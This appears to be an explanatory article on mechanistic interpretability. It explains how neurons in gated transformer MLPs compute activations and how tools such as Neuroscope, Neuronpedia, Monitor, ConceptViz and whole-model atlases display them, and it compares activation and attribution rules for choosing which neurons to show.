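# Displaying neuron activations in large language models and making single neurons understandable to analysts

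## What a neuron in a language model is and what a neuron display shows

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token, usually a word or part of a word. Much of that computation happens in units called neurons. Each neuron produces one number, its activation, for each token in the text. A neuron display is a program that shows these activations by colouring the words on which a chosen neuron is strongly active. It also shows other texts that activate the same neuron. Many displays add a short plain-language description of the neuron and an estimate of how it affected the model's answer.

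The arithmetic inside a neuron is simple, and researchers know it exactly. But as Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out, they don't know why millions of these operations together produce the behaviour they observe. Neuron displays belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain this by taking networks apart into components.

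### The residual stream

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. For example, a common tokenizer cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). The model then looks up a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each token. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 numbers.

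This vector passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the vector for "bat" can lose its animal associations if "baseball" came before. The MLP part (for multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward part) works on each token's vector separately, and this is where the neurons are. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes a new vector and adds it to the old one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, introduced the name residual stream for the running total. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write it for layer *i* as

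r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i),

where a(i) is what attention adds and m(i) is what the MLP adds. After the last layer the model converts the total into one score for every token in its vocabulary, and from those scores into probabilities for the next token.

### One neuron, worked through

In older networks, a neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces any negative result with zero, a rule called ReLU. Its output is therefore either zero (inactive) or positive (active). Feucht and Bau (2024) give an example in *Neuron Interpretation* with inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. The sum is 0.666, which the neuron passes on unchanged because it is positive.

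Most current open models instead use gated MLP layers, in which each neuron computes two weighted sums, passes one through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by the other. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, found that these layers predicted held-out text better than ReLU layers of the same size. Shazeer had no explanation and credited the success to "divine benevolence". According to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), the SwiGLU variant has since become standard in models such as Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, but the theoretical reasons for its success remain poorly understood.

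For one neuron and one token, the formula is

activation = SiLU(gate · x) × (up · x).

Here x is the token's residual stream after being normalised to a standard size. The gate vector and the up vector are the neuron's two lists of weights, learned in training. The dot stands for multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results, which measures how far x points in the direction of the gate or up vector. SiLU, also called Swish, is the function SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)). It is almost equal to z for large positive z and almost zero for large negative z. In between, it falls to a minimum of about −0.28.

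The neuron then multiplies its activation by a third list of weights, its output vector, and adds the result to the residual stream. A whole layer does this for all its neurons at once. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) gives the usual compact form:

MLP(x) = W_down [SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x].

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Each neuron has one row of W_gate, one row of W_up and one column of W_down, which is its output vector. Some authors write "in" for "up" and "out" for "down".

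In an invented example, a model's residual stream has three entries, and one of its neurons has gate vector (3, 1, 0), up vector (0, 1, −1) and output vector (0.5, 0, −0.2). The text is "From Boston to Seattle", with one token per word. At "Boston", x is (1, 1, −1). The gate sum is 3 + 1 + 0 = 4, and SiLU(4) is 3.93. The up sum is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. The activation is 3.93 × 2 = 7.86, and the neuron adds 7.86 times its output vector, or (3.93, 0, −1.57), to the residual stream.

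At "Seattle", let x be (1, −1, 1). The gate sum is 2, which SiLU turns into 1.76, and the up sum is −2, so the activation is 1.76 × −2 = −3.52. The neuron therefore adds (−1.76, 0, 0.70), which points in the opposite direction from what it added at "Boston".

| Token | x | gate · x | SiLU(gate · x) | up · x | Activation | On the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From | (−1, −1, 1) | −4 | −0.07 | −2 | 0.14 | no visible colour |
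| Boston | (1, 1, −1) | 4 | 3.93 | 2 | 7.86 | deep red |
| to | (−1, 1, −1) | −2 | −0.24 | 2 | −0.48 | faint blue |
| Seattle | (1, −1, 1) | 2 | 1.76 | −2 | −3.52 | medium blue |

The last column is the display. The program converts each activation into a shade, red for positive and blue for negative in this example, and prints the sentence with its tokens tinted. A token's colour depends on everything up to and including that token, because attention has already mixed the earlier words into x. The cause of a bright "Seattle" may therefore be several words to its left, but never to its right, since models of this kind compute each token's vector without access to later text. The shades are relative, so if the deepest red stands for 7.86, a token with a value of 0.14 looks uncoloured.

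### Two poles

A gated neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so it has two poles, and an analyst has to read each of them separately. For every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat version of the Llama model, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, collected one set of texts with the highest activations and another with the lowest. For one neuron, the lowest activations came from passages about Portland, Puget Sound and homes for sale in Kent, Washington, and the highest came from passages that mention the east coast, the eastern Sierra or a US East Coast time stamp. This neuron's poles form a pair, west and east, but a neuron's two poles need not be related, and a description of one can be useless for the other.

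The sign of a gated neuron's activation has no meaning on its own. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that if one reverses the signs of both the up vector and the output vector, the displayed activation changes sign, but the neuron still adds the same thing to the residual stream. Whether a positive or negative activation encourages or suppresses something therefore depends on the output vector.

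The final activation also doesn't show the signs of the factors that produced it, since a positive value may come from two positive factors or two negative ones. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) presents a display that keeps all four sign combinations apart, and shows why this matters with a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B, an open model. The neuron's output vector points towards the word "again". On 67.7 per cent of tokens the gate sum is positive and the up sum negative, so the activation is negative, and the most negative values tend to come just before words like "meanwhile", "instead" or "later". In texts where "again" is a likely next word, such as those that have just reached "once", both sums are usually negative. SiLU then gives a slightly negative value, which is multiplied by the negative up sum to produce a modest positive activation that makes "again" more likely.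 A display that showed only the largest positive and negative activations would have missed this pattern, the only one that explains the neuron's connection with "again".

The same neuron appears in the 2025 paper with its signs reversed, so there the weak *negative* activations favour "again". Both accounts can be right because of the symmetry just described. An analyst comparing two tools or papers should check the sign convention before concluding that they disagree.

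One benefit of multiplying two sums is precision. Gerstner and Schütze found that the gate and up vectors are close to perpendicular in most neurons. Yet in several neurons they examined closely, both vectors test for the same concept in different ways, which they call double checking. One such neuron in OLMo-7B promotes the word "well" when both tests indicate that "well" is a plausible continuation, and its strongest activation in their sample is on "Oh". With a single test, a neuron would respond to half of all possible directions of x. Requiring two perpendicular tests to both be positive reduces this to a quarter.

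### The number of neurons

The 8-billion-parameter model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or 458,752 neurons in total. With two poles each, they have 917,504 poles. Every neuron has an activation on every token, so a 100-token prompt produces almost 46 million activations. The largest Llama 3 model has 126 layers of 53,248 neurons, or about 6.7 million neurons in total.

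No one can look at all of this. An expert annotator working with Choi and colleagues needed about 3.6 minutes to describe one pole of one neuron. At that pace, describing the neurons of the smaller Llama model alone would take around 55,000 hours, or more than 27 years of full-time work. Any display must therefore leave out nearly everything, and its rules for selecting neurons and texts shape what the analyst comes to believe.

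### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Many neurons appear not to stand for one recognisable thing. If every neuron did, selection would be the main difficulty. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) cites a well-known example from an image model, in which one neuron responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Anthropic's researchers concluded that the neuron is the most natural unit of computation but not a natural unit for human understanding.

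Superposition is a hypothesis that would explain the polysemanticity observed in neurons. It holds that the network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations and letting these directions overlap. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart. The first concept sets the two neurons to (1, 0), the second to (−0.5, 0.87) and the third to (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron responds to all three, so anyone who studies it alone will find it polysemantic. The arrangement works as long as the concepts seldom occur together, since two at once would interfere with each other. A layer with thousands of neurons has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions.

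A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. For example, two neurons may store just two concepts, with the first neuron holding their sum and the second their difference. Each neuron then responds to both concepts, even though each concept could have had its own neuron. A neuron may also only seem polysemantic because the analyst doesn't know the concept that connects its examples. A neuron that tracked entropy would respond to heating and to the mixing of gases, which would seem unrelated to a reader who had never studied thermodynamics. So a puzzling set of example texts is evidence that a neuron is hard to interpret, but only weak evidence of the reason.

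If superposition is the main cause, however, it makes sense to look for the overlapping directions themselves, which led researchers to the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. An SAE is a separate network trained to turn a vector from inside the language model into a longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and to rebuild the vector from that list. Each entry in the list is an SAE feature and corresponds to a direction in the model. Since only a few features are active at a time, researchers hope each will stand for one thing. However, they have to train the extra network, and its imperfect reconstruction leaves a remainder that no feature explains. Arora and colleagues also note that SAE features can be polysemantic too. In their experiments, neurons traced a behaviour as compactly as SAE features did, and about a hundred neurons were enough to control whether the model made a verb agree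 with its subject. Researchers again disagree about how many neurons are polysemantic.

### What an analyst wants to know

People use a neuron display to investigate a problem. Often the model gave a wrong answer, and the analyst wants to know what inside it contributed. Analysts also look for spurious cues, which are parts of the prompt that are irrelevant to the question but influence the answer anyway. Choi and colleagues report that "bible" neurons were active on prompts unrelated to the Bible. They suggest that superposition may be responsible and that seeing such misfires could help locate the low-level sources of a model's mistakes.

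In an audit, the analyst looks for computation that the model's written answer does not reveal, without a particular error to explain. Arora and colleagues studied prompts that require the model to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They found small groups of neurons that carry the intermediate step, and could change the model's output by altering those neurons' activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists greater assurance about how AI systems behave among the field's aims, and such an audit is one way to seek it.

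For any of these purposes, an analyst needs to know what makes a neuron fire, what its firing changes, and whether that change matters for the output in question. The coloured texts give evidence on the first question, which researchers have studied most. The second depends on the output vector, which methods known as lenses can translate into words that become more or less likely. On the third, the invented neuron above adds (3.93, 0, −1.57) at "Boston", but if another neuron adds the opposite vector, the model's answer stays the same however deep the red. Conversely, Choi and colleagues sometimes found that a behaviour depended on neurons whose activations were well below the levels in those neurons' top example texts.

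## Choosing a tool: neuron pages, prompt views and whole-model atlases

The tools differ most in what an analyst needs before opening them. A neuron page requires a neuron's layer and number. A prompt view requires a text, such as a question that the model got wrong, and lists neurons that were active or influential on it. An atlas requires neither, since it lays out all the neurons of a model, or a large sample, for browsing. Someone investigating a wrong answer usually has a text but no neuron number, so they would start with a prompt view and then open the neuron pages for candidates it lists.

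### Neuron pages

The simplest neuron pages are on Neuroscope, a website the researcher Neel Nanda published in 2022. Each page shows the 20 texts on which one neuron reached its highest activations, with the tokens coloured. *DeepDecipher* (Garde, Kran and Barez, 2023) reports that, depending on the model, Nanda searched 9 billion tokens of web pages, 2 billion tokens from a mixed collection called the Pile, or 1.7 billion tokens of web text and Python code. Such a large search can catch rare triggers. But each text is 1,024 tokens long, so for a model that processed the Pile, a page contains only about one in every 100,000 tokens searched. If the top 20 texts all concern chess, the neuron may still activate mostly on other subjects, and the page would not show this.

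In 2023 OpenAI released *Language models can explain neurons in language models* with a viewer and GPT-4's written description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of an older open model. An analyst could now get a first idea of a neuron in seconds. Gerstner and Schütze describe a later OpenAI viewer, part of a 2024 toolkit for small models, that also shows texts from lower activation ranges, such as the weaker half of a neuron's activations, so the analyst can check whether a description fits only the strongest activations. The viewer also lists similar neurons and the tokens that best match the neuron's input and output weights.

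DeepDecipher combined Neuroscope's texts with OpenAI's descriptions and added data from Neuron to Graph, a method that replaces tokens in a strongly activating text to find which ones the neuron's activation depends on. The method then draws the important tokens as a small graph that ends at the token where the neuron fires. An analyst can search these graphs for a token and get a list of neurons that respond to it. In a six-layer model, Garde and colleagues found eight neurons for "apple". Five were about the company, two about the fruit, and one was ambiguous.

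The same search found seven neurons for "hello" and none for "hola", which Garde and colleagues link to the English filtering of the training data. But the graphs come from each neuron's top texts, so the search would miss a neuron that responds only moderately to "hola". Garde and colleagues also treat the counts for emotion words, such as 20 for "love" and 3 for "hate", as a rough sign of how finely the model distinguishes emotions. These counts don't separate love as an emotion from looser uses of the word, such as loving a film or a sandwich.

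Unlike these pages, GLUScope shows a gated neuron's four sign combinations separately. For each combination, it ranks texts by the gate sum, the SiLU value, the up sum and the final activation, and shows up to 16 texts per ranking, or up to 256 per neuron. It searches about 20 million tokens, far fewer than Neuroscope, so it is more likely to miss rare triggers. GLUScope cuts each text off two tokens after the one of interest, so analysts can see what came next without scrolling through a long document. Seeing what came next is important for neurons that help to predict the next word.

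Neuronpedia, an open-source platform created by Johnny Lin, began as a game in which players wrote descriptions of neurons. It collected more than 10,000 descriptions before dropping the game in early 2024 to serve a wider range of research. Some of the old neuron pages remain. On one page, for a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, a user's description lists names such as "Volstead" and "Wilbur", notes that the neuron detects only the "Wil" in "Wilbur", and adds "things or people described negatively". GPT-4-turbo's description of the same neuron is "parts of compound words or fragments that form part of a larger word". The descriptions overlap, since "Wil" is a fragment, but they imply different activations on new text. The page shows no score for either, so a reader has to check the exemplars to choose between them.

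By October 2026 Neuronpedia covered about 40 models and let users search more than 50 million vectors, but most of its recent additions are SAE features, lenses and other learned directions, so analysts often won't find a page for a neuron in a recent model. One of its feature pages, for Google's chat model Gemma-3-27B-IT, gives the description "monitoring and observing" and lists the output tokens that the feature promotes most, nearly all of them forms of "monitor". The exemplars on the page come from 238,145 chat prompts of 512 tokens each.

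Neuron pages show what makes a known neuron fire, but pages that rely on exemplars alone can leave out the neuron's effect on later computation. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give the example of neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This neuron adds "John" to the residual stream when the prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description by Choi and colleagues covers when the neuron is active but doesn't mention John, so anyone searching those descriptions for "John" would miss it.

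### Prompt views

Analysts can use a prompt view to find candidate neurons. LM Debugger, from 2022, is an early example. According to Gerstner and Schütze, it shows the neurons that were most prominently active in a single prediction and analyses what each contributes to the output. The user can then adjust the activations to try to correct the prediction.

NeuronautLLM (Woodman, Wen and colleagues, 2024, *Exploring the neural landscape*) also starts from the user's text. It identifies the neurons influential for a prompt and displays them in simple but information-dense visualisations. These neurons may overlap little with the most active ones, because neurons can cancel each other out.

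NeuronautLLM combines its visualisations with explanations and classifications of the neurons. Without these, a prompt view that listed 50 neurons with 20 exemplars each would give the analyst 1,000 excerpts for a single prompt, more than most people could manage. Explanations summarise each neuron in a phrase, and classifications let the analyst deal with neurons in groups. But both are prepared in advance, so any errors in them carry over from prompt to prompt. A misleading description will appear wherever its neuron does, and an analyst who filters by class may never see a misclassified neuron.

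Woodman and colleagues applied the system to model reasoning and social bias, which place different demands on a display. In a reasoning problem, the interesting neurons often stand for something the prompt never mentions, such as the state that connects a city to its state capital. Colouring the prompt's words therefore does little to help an analyst recognise such a neuron, and the analyst has to rely on its explanation.

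To investigate bias, an analyst can compare prompts such as "The nurse went home because" and "The surgeon went home because", and look for neurons that are influential in only one of them. Many of these neurons will reflect ordinary differences between the jobs, such as working on hospital wards or in operating theatres. Explanations and classifications can help the analyst set those aside and concentrate on neurons connected with gender. Even then, a description such as "female pronouns" doesn't establish whether the neuron contributes to a biased answer or responds to a pronoun that the model has already selected.

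Monitor, which the independent research lab Transluce released in 2024, places this kind of display next to a chat with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When the analyst asks a question, Monitor shows the model's answer and a list of neurons that stand out in the conversation, each with its description from Choi and colleagues. Because the list is long, Monitor groups neurons with related descriptions and highlights groups that seem unexpected for the prompt. The analyst can also steer the model by typing a concept and choosing whether to strengthen or suppress the neurons Monitor finds with matching descriptions.

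In a comment on *Introducing Transluce*, the founders' letter announcing the lab, a reader described using Monitor to investigate a counting error. When the reader asked how many rs are in "berry", the model answered zero. Monitor showed clusters of neurons related to currency and Indian cities, which the reader connected with "Rs", the abbreviation for rupees. After the reader suppressed those neurons, the model correctly answered two. The example shows how quickly a prompt view can suggest an explanation that few people would have thought of. It is weak evidence that the explanation is right, because the reader reported only one question and no comparison with suppressing an unrelated group of neurons.

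A cluster's label is also two steps away from the data, because it summarises several neuron descriptions, each of which summarises a set of exemplars. An analyst who sees an "Indian cities" cluster should therefore read the exemplars for each of its neurons. These may show that only some of the neurons respond to Indian cities, or that they do so only at activations far above the level reached on "berry". Choi and colleagues saw "bible" neurons on unrelated prompts, which suggests that a description can be correct for a neuron's strongest activations but wrong for a particular weak one.

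A prompt view can also use SAE features. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) presents a chat interface that listed the features with the largest estimated effect on a chosen output token and let users change them. All of the features came from layer 19, so the interface did not show other layers separately. Goodfire found that many of the most influential features fired on punctuation or special tokens. The automated labels tended to describe those tokens and miss the contextual information the features stored there. The company also removed a significant portion of the harmful features before release, which is sensible for a public demo but prevents anyone auditing the model for harmful behaviour from seeing those features in the interface.

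Prompt views are useful for seeing which neurons may have contributed to one answer. They omit any neurons below the list's cut-off, and a single prompt doesn't show how the same neurons behave elsewhere. For example, a neuron that is active on nearly every prompt may appear at the top of the list even if it has nothing to do with the question. An analyst can check for this on the neuron's page.

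### ConceptViz and searches that start from a concept

An analyst may want to know whether the model represents a certain idea, without having a particular neuron or puzzling answer to start from. Three members of the NeuronautLLM team later worked on *ConceptViz*, a tool for this purpose. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) use SAE features instead of neurons because they regard polysemantic neurons as too difficult to interpret. Their system covers Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google, with one 16,384-feature SAE for each of its 26 layers, or 425,984 features in total.

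The user types a concept in the first of six linked views. An embedding model, which maps texts with similar meanings to nearby vectors, compares the query with the written description of every feature. The second view recommends a layer by counting how many of the 10, 100 and 1,000 best matches come from each layer's SAE, ranking the SAEs on each count, and averaging the three ranks. An SAE that ranks first, third and second, for example, scores (1 + 3 + 2) / 3 = 2, and a lower score is better.

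The third view is a map on which features with similar descriptions lie near each other. The fourth gives details of a selected feature, including the words it promotes and a chart that ranks the same text segments in two ways: by how strongly they activate the feature, and by how close they are in meaning to its description. If the description is good, the two rankings should roughly agree. A segment with high activation but low similarity suggests the description has left something out. In the last two views, the user can test the feature on new text and see how the model's writing changes when the feature is made stronger or weaker.

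In one demonstration, a user searched for "plant" and found a feature in layer 4 with the description "references to plants and plant-related topics". One segment in the chart activated the feature strongly but was far from the description in meaning, because it used "plant" to mean a factory. The feature therefore responded at least partly to the word itself, which the description did not mention. When the user strengthened the feature, the model's continuation of a sentence about a beautiful garden contained more plants. When the user suppressed it, the continuation shifted towards the surroundings and the narrator's emotions.

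Another search, for "superhero", shows why it is useful to test examples that should not activate a feature. One feature was active on superhero names and on *Harry Potter*, but not on Hercules or Sun Wukong, the monkey hero of Chinese folklore. The user concluded that it was specific to characters from entertainment franchises. From a list of top exemplars alone, the user might have thought it responded to heroes in general.

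The weakness of this approach is that the search uses descriptions, not activations. The chart can reveal a bad description only after the search has found the feature, and a search for plants may miss a plant feature described as "green objects". An empty result is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks a concept. Li and colleagues took their descriptions from Neuronpedia, where GPT-4o-mini had written them from top-activating texts, so ConceptViz also has the same gaps as Neuronpedia's pages.

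### Whole-model atlases

An atlas is useful for questions about the whole population of neurons, such as how common a certain kind is or which layers it occurs in. The Neuron Persona Library's *What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed* (2026) covers all 442,368 neurons of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. Each layer is a square and each neuron is a dot. The colour of a dot depends on how the model answered "Who are you?" with that neuron pushed up or down. With neuron 271 in layer 7 pushed up, for example, the model answered that it was a smallpox virus. Clicking on a dot opens the full reply.

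Because the atlas includes every neuron, it can show how often an effect occurs. The model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI in 34,220 of 884,736 replies, or about 3.9 per cent, and a second chart gives the share for each layer. No neuron page could provide these figures, and a prompt view would cover only the neurons at the top of its list. But the colours concern only one question, and the Neuron Persona Library warns that a neuron may act differently on other prompts. They also show what happens when someone forces a neuron to an artificial value, not what makes it fire in ordinary text, so a "smallpox" dot doesn't mean that the neuron detects smallpox. The labels come from another AI model, and no human has checked them.

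Breen's *Who does Talkie say it is?* presents an atlas for Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931. It looks much like the Qwen atlas but covers only a sample of the neurons, and positions without a listed entry are grey. Part of the search concentrated on later layers, so any extra colour there may only reflect where the search took place, rather than a greater number of neurons that change the model's persona. Breen cautions that the samples don't establish how common anything is in the model as a whole. Before drawing a conclusion from any atlas, an analyst should check whether its blank areas were searched.

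Goodfire's neuron atlas accompanies *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only some of its MLP neurons. AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote the descriptions. Tigges and colleagues also divided each neuron's firings into modes, which are groups of firings that serve the same function in the network. This is valuable in an atlas, where a reader may see only a short phrase for each neuron. For example, one neuron is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes, which a short phrase could easily leave out.

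A flaw in the labelling method can systematically bias a statistic about a whole model. Cammarata reports an example from Goodfire's own research in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. A tool had labelled a neuron for the *Titanic* as also having unrelated functions. The tool looked only at the text before the neuron fired, so it missed that the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". A careful reader might notice this mistake on a single neuron page, but across hundreds of thousands of neurons it would make the model appear more polysemantic than it is.

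### Models, upkeep and access

A neuron's number has no meaning outside its own model, so the model being studied often determines which tool to use. Options are limited for neurons in modern gated models. Shone and Dunlap observe that most current interpretability tools use learned features, directions in the residual stream, or separate models that describe activations in words. An analyst who can choose the model may do best to pick one that several tools cover. For example, Monitor shows neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and Neuronpedia has SAE features for the same model.

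| Tool | Year | Models | Unit shown | Starting point | Data behind it | Latest known access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscope | 2022 | 25 small or older models | Neuron | Neuron number | 1.7 to 9 billion tokens per model | Website, not updated for newer models |
| OpenAI's neuron viewer | 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Neuron | Neuron number | Top texts and GPT-4 descriptions | Public data and code |
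| DeepDecipher | 2023 | Same 25 as Neuroscope | Neuron | Neuron number or token | Neuroscope, OpenAI's descriptions, token graphs | Website in 2023; can run locally |
| Neuronpedia | 2023 | About 40 | Mostly SAE features | Number, description or text | Varies by model | Online in October 2026 |
| NeuronautLLM | 2024 | Transformer language models | Neuron | Prompt | Neuron explanations and classifications | Journal article |
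| Monitor | 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Neuron | Prompt | Descriptions and exemplars from Choi and colleagues | Public code |
| Goodfire's Llama 3 preview | 2024 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | SAE feature | Prompt | Chat conversations | Retired by February 2026 |
| ConceptViz | 2025 | Gemma-2-2b | SAE feature | Concept | 4.7 million tokens, GPT-4o-mini descriptions | Public code |
| GLUScope | 2026 | OLMo-7B | Neuron, by sign combination | Neuron number | 20 million tokens | Website and public code, February 2026 |
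| Neuron Persona Library | 2026 | Qwen3-8B | Neuron | Whole model | Replies to "Who are you?" | Online in October 2026 |
| Talkie Persona Library | 2026 | Talkie | Sampled neurons | Whole model | Replies to "Who are you?" | Online in October 2026 |
| Goodfire's neuron atlas | 2026 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Neuron | Whole model | Study by Tigges and colleagues | Online in November 2026 |

Hosted tools can disappear while people still depend on them. Goodfire's preview, for example, lasted less than 18 months. An analyst who expects to defend an interpretation later should therefore save the exemplars, the activations and the exact model version. Public code helps, although running an interface such as Monitor also requires a computer that can run the language model. GLUScope reduces the computation needed because its makers have published the recorded activations for every neuron in OLMo-7B. Users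 can build a page for any of these neurons without running the model on all the texts again.

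## Choosing which neurons to show for a prompt

A prompt view for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct can show only a few dozen of the model's 458,752 neurons. The program scores every neuron on the prompt and shows those with the highest scores, so the scoring rule determines which neurons the analyst sees.

### Activation, raw and rescaled

The simplest rule ranks neurons by raw activation. It needs no extra computation, because the model calculates the activations anyway. Each neuron has one activation per token, so the program has to combine them into one score, for example by taking the largest. The program also has to ignore the sign, or neurons with strongly negative activations will never appear.

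Neurons have different scales, and in a gated neuron the scale is partly an accident of training. Doubling a neuron's up vector and halving its output vector would double its activation on every token, but the neuron would add the same thing to the residual stream. It would rise in the ranking even though the model's behavior hadn't changed.

Monitor divides a neuron's activation by the neuron's own 1 − 10⁻⁵ quantile, the value it exceeds on only one token in 100,000. A score near 1 therefore means that the neuron is about as active as it ever gets in ordinary text. Doubling the neuron's up vector doesn't change the score, because it doubles both the activation and the quantile. But the score measures how unusual an activation is, and an unusual activation may have no effect. For example, a neuron that hardly ever rises above 0.01 gets a score of 1 for an activation of 0.01. The quantile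 is also hard to estimate, because only about ten tokens in a million exceed it.

### Attribution and matched prompts

Attribution estimates how much a neuron's activation contributed to a particular output. The analyst chooses a token, such as the first word of the model's answer, and the program computes

attribution = e · ∂z/∂e,

where e is the activation and z is the log-probability of the chosen token. The gradient, ∂z/∂e, is the rate at which z changes when e changes slightly. Multiplying it by e estimates how far z would fall if e dropped to zero, on the assumption that the rate stays constant. A positive attribution means that the neuron made the token more likely, and a negative one that it made the token less likely.

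One backward pass, a calculation that runs from the output back through the network, gives the gradients for all neurons at once. Switching off each neuron in turn would measure the effects directly but require a separate run of the model each time. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations to test for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, an earlier Google DeepMind model.

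If the analyst has two prompts that differ in one respect, the program can score each neuron by the difference between its activations on the two prompts, multiplied by the gradient. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) explains the method with singular and plural subjects, "key" and "keys". A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the change from "key" to "keys" and the model's choice of verb depends on that response. Ordinary attribution is the special case in which the activation being compared against is zero, and Arora and colleagues use it when they have no matched prompt.

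Comparing matched prompts filters out neurons that respond to what the two texts share, such as the chat format and most of the punctuation, but the analyst has to know which difference to test. The comparison also omits neurons that the model needs for both prompts, such as one that detects that a verb should come next.

The invented example below applies all four rules to two neurons. Neuron A has an activation of 4, an extreme quantile of 5 and a gradient of 0.01. Neuron B has an activation of 1, an extreme quantile of 10 and a gradient of 0.5. On the matched prompt, their activations are 3.9 and 0.2.

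| Rule | Neuron A | Neuron B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activation | 4 | 1 | A |
| Activation ÷ extreme quantile | 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8 | 1 ÷ 10 = 0.1 | A |
| Attribution | 4 × 0.01 = 0.04 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | B |
| Matched prompts | (4 − 3.9) × 0.01 = 0.001 | (1 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.4 | B |

A ranks first under both activation rules, but its attribution of 0.04 implies that switching it off would reduce the token's probability by only about 4 per cent, compared with about 39 per cent for B.

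Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) compared eight rules for scoring neurons in Llama-3.1-8B in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. For each of about a million prompts, they took the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer, then grouped neurons that kept appearing together. A group passed their test on a prompt if, in at least one layer, switching off the group changed the model's prediction but switching off nearly all the other neurons instead did not.

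| Score | Prompts on which some group passed |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × gradient | 9.04% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × length of output vector | 2.74% |
| Raw activation | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation | 2.53% |

As a control, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between the groups that attribution had found. The shuffled groups passed on 2.91 per cent of prompts, slightly more than the groups from any rule that used activation alone. Differences in scale can't be the main reason activation did so poorly, because multiplying it by the length of the output vector corrects for scale and hardly helped.

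The test favours attribution because it counts only neurons that affect the next token. An activation rule is better for an auditor who wants to know whether a neuron for exam questions fired on a prompt, even if it had no effect on the next token.

Attribution also depends on the choice of z. If a model answers "zero" when the correct answer is "two", the analyst can use the log-probability of "zero" or the difference between the log-probabilities of the two words. The difference filters out neurons that raise the probability of number words in general. Over their broad mix of prompts, however, Shilov and colleagues got slightly worse results with the margin between the model's top two predictions (8.74 per cent) than with the top prediction alone.

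Even a good ranking can miss neurons with a known role. Earlier research had found that 28 neurons in layer 18 of this model take part in addition. When Shilov and colleagues ranked that layer's neurons by average attribution over 256 addition prompts, the top 40 included 17 of the 28. The method did better on questions about weekdays, where it found 14 of 15.

### Where the gradient misleads

A gradient measures the effect of slightly changing an activation, but the analyst wants to know the effect of removing the neuron. These effects can differ greatly if several neurons perform the same function.

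Suppose two neurons each add 5 to a token's logit, for a total of 10. Let z = log σ(logit), where σ is the function that converts the logit into a probability. Since σ(10) is about 0.99995, the token is almost certain, and a slight change in the logit barely changes z. The gradient of z with respect to the logit is 1 − σ(10), or about 0.000045, and each neuron's attribution is 5 times that.

| | Logit | Probability | Fall in z |
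|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution's estimate for either neuron | | | 0.0002 |
| Switching off one neuron | 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| Switching off both | 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 |

The estimate is about 30 times too small for one neuron, and it does not show that the pair accounts for the model's confidence. The ranking may still be correct, because the near-certainty at the output shrinks every neuron's attribution on this prompt by the same factor. But if a program drops neurons below a fixed cut-off or averages attributions over many prompts, the prompts on which the model is confident will have almost no effect on the result.

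Using the logit as z solves the problem in this example and gives each neuron an attribution of 5. Another remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient as the activations rise from zero to their actual values. If both neurons rise together, each gets an attribution of about 0.35, half of their joint effect. The averaging takes several backward passes, and Arora and colleagues used ten. They got better results from one pass with RelP, which treats the network's nonlinear steps as constant multipliers when it computes the gradient.

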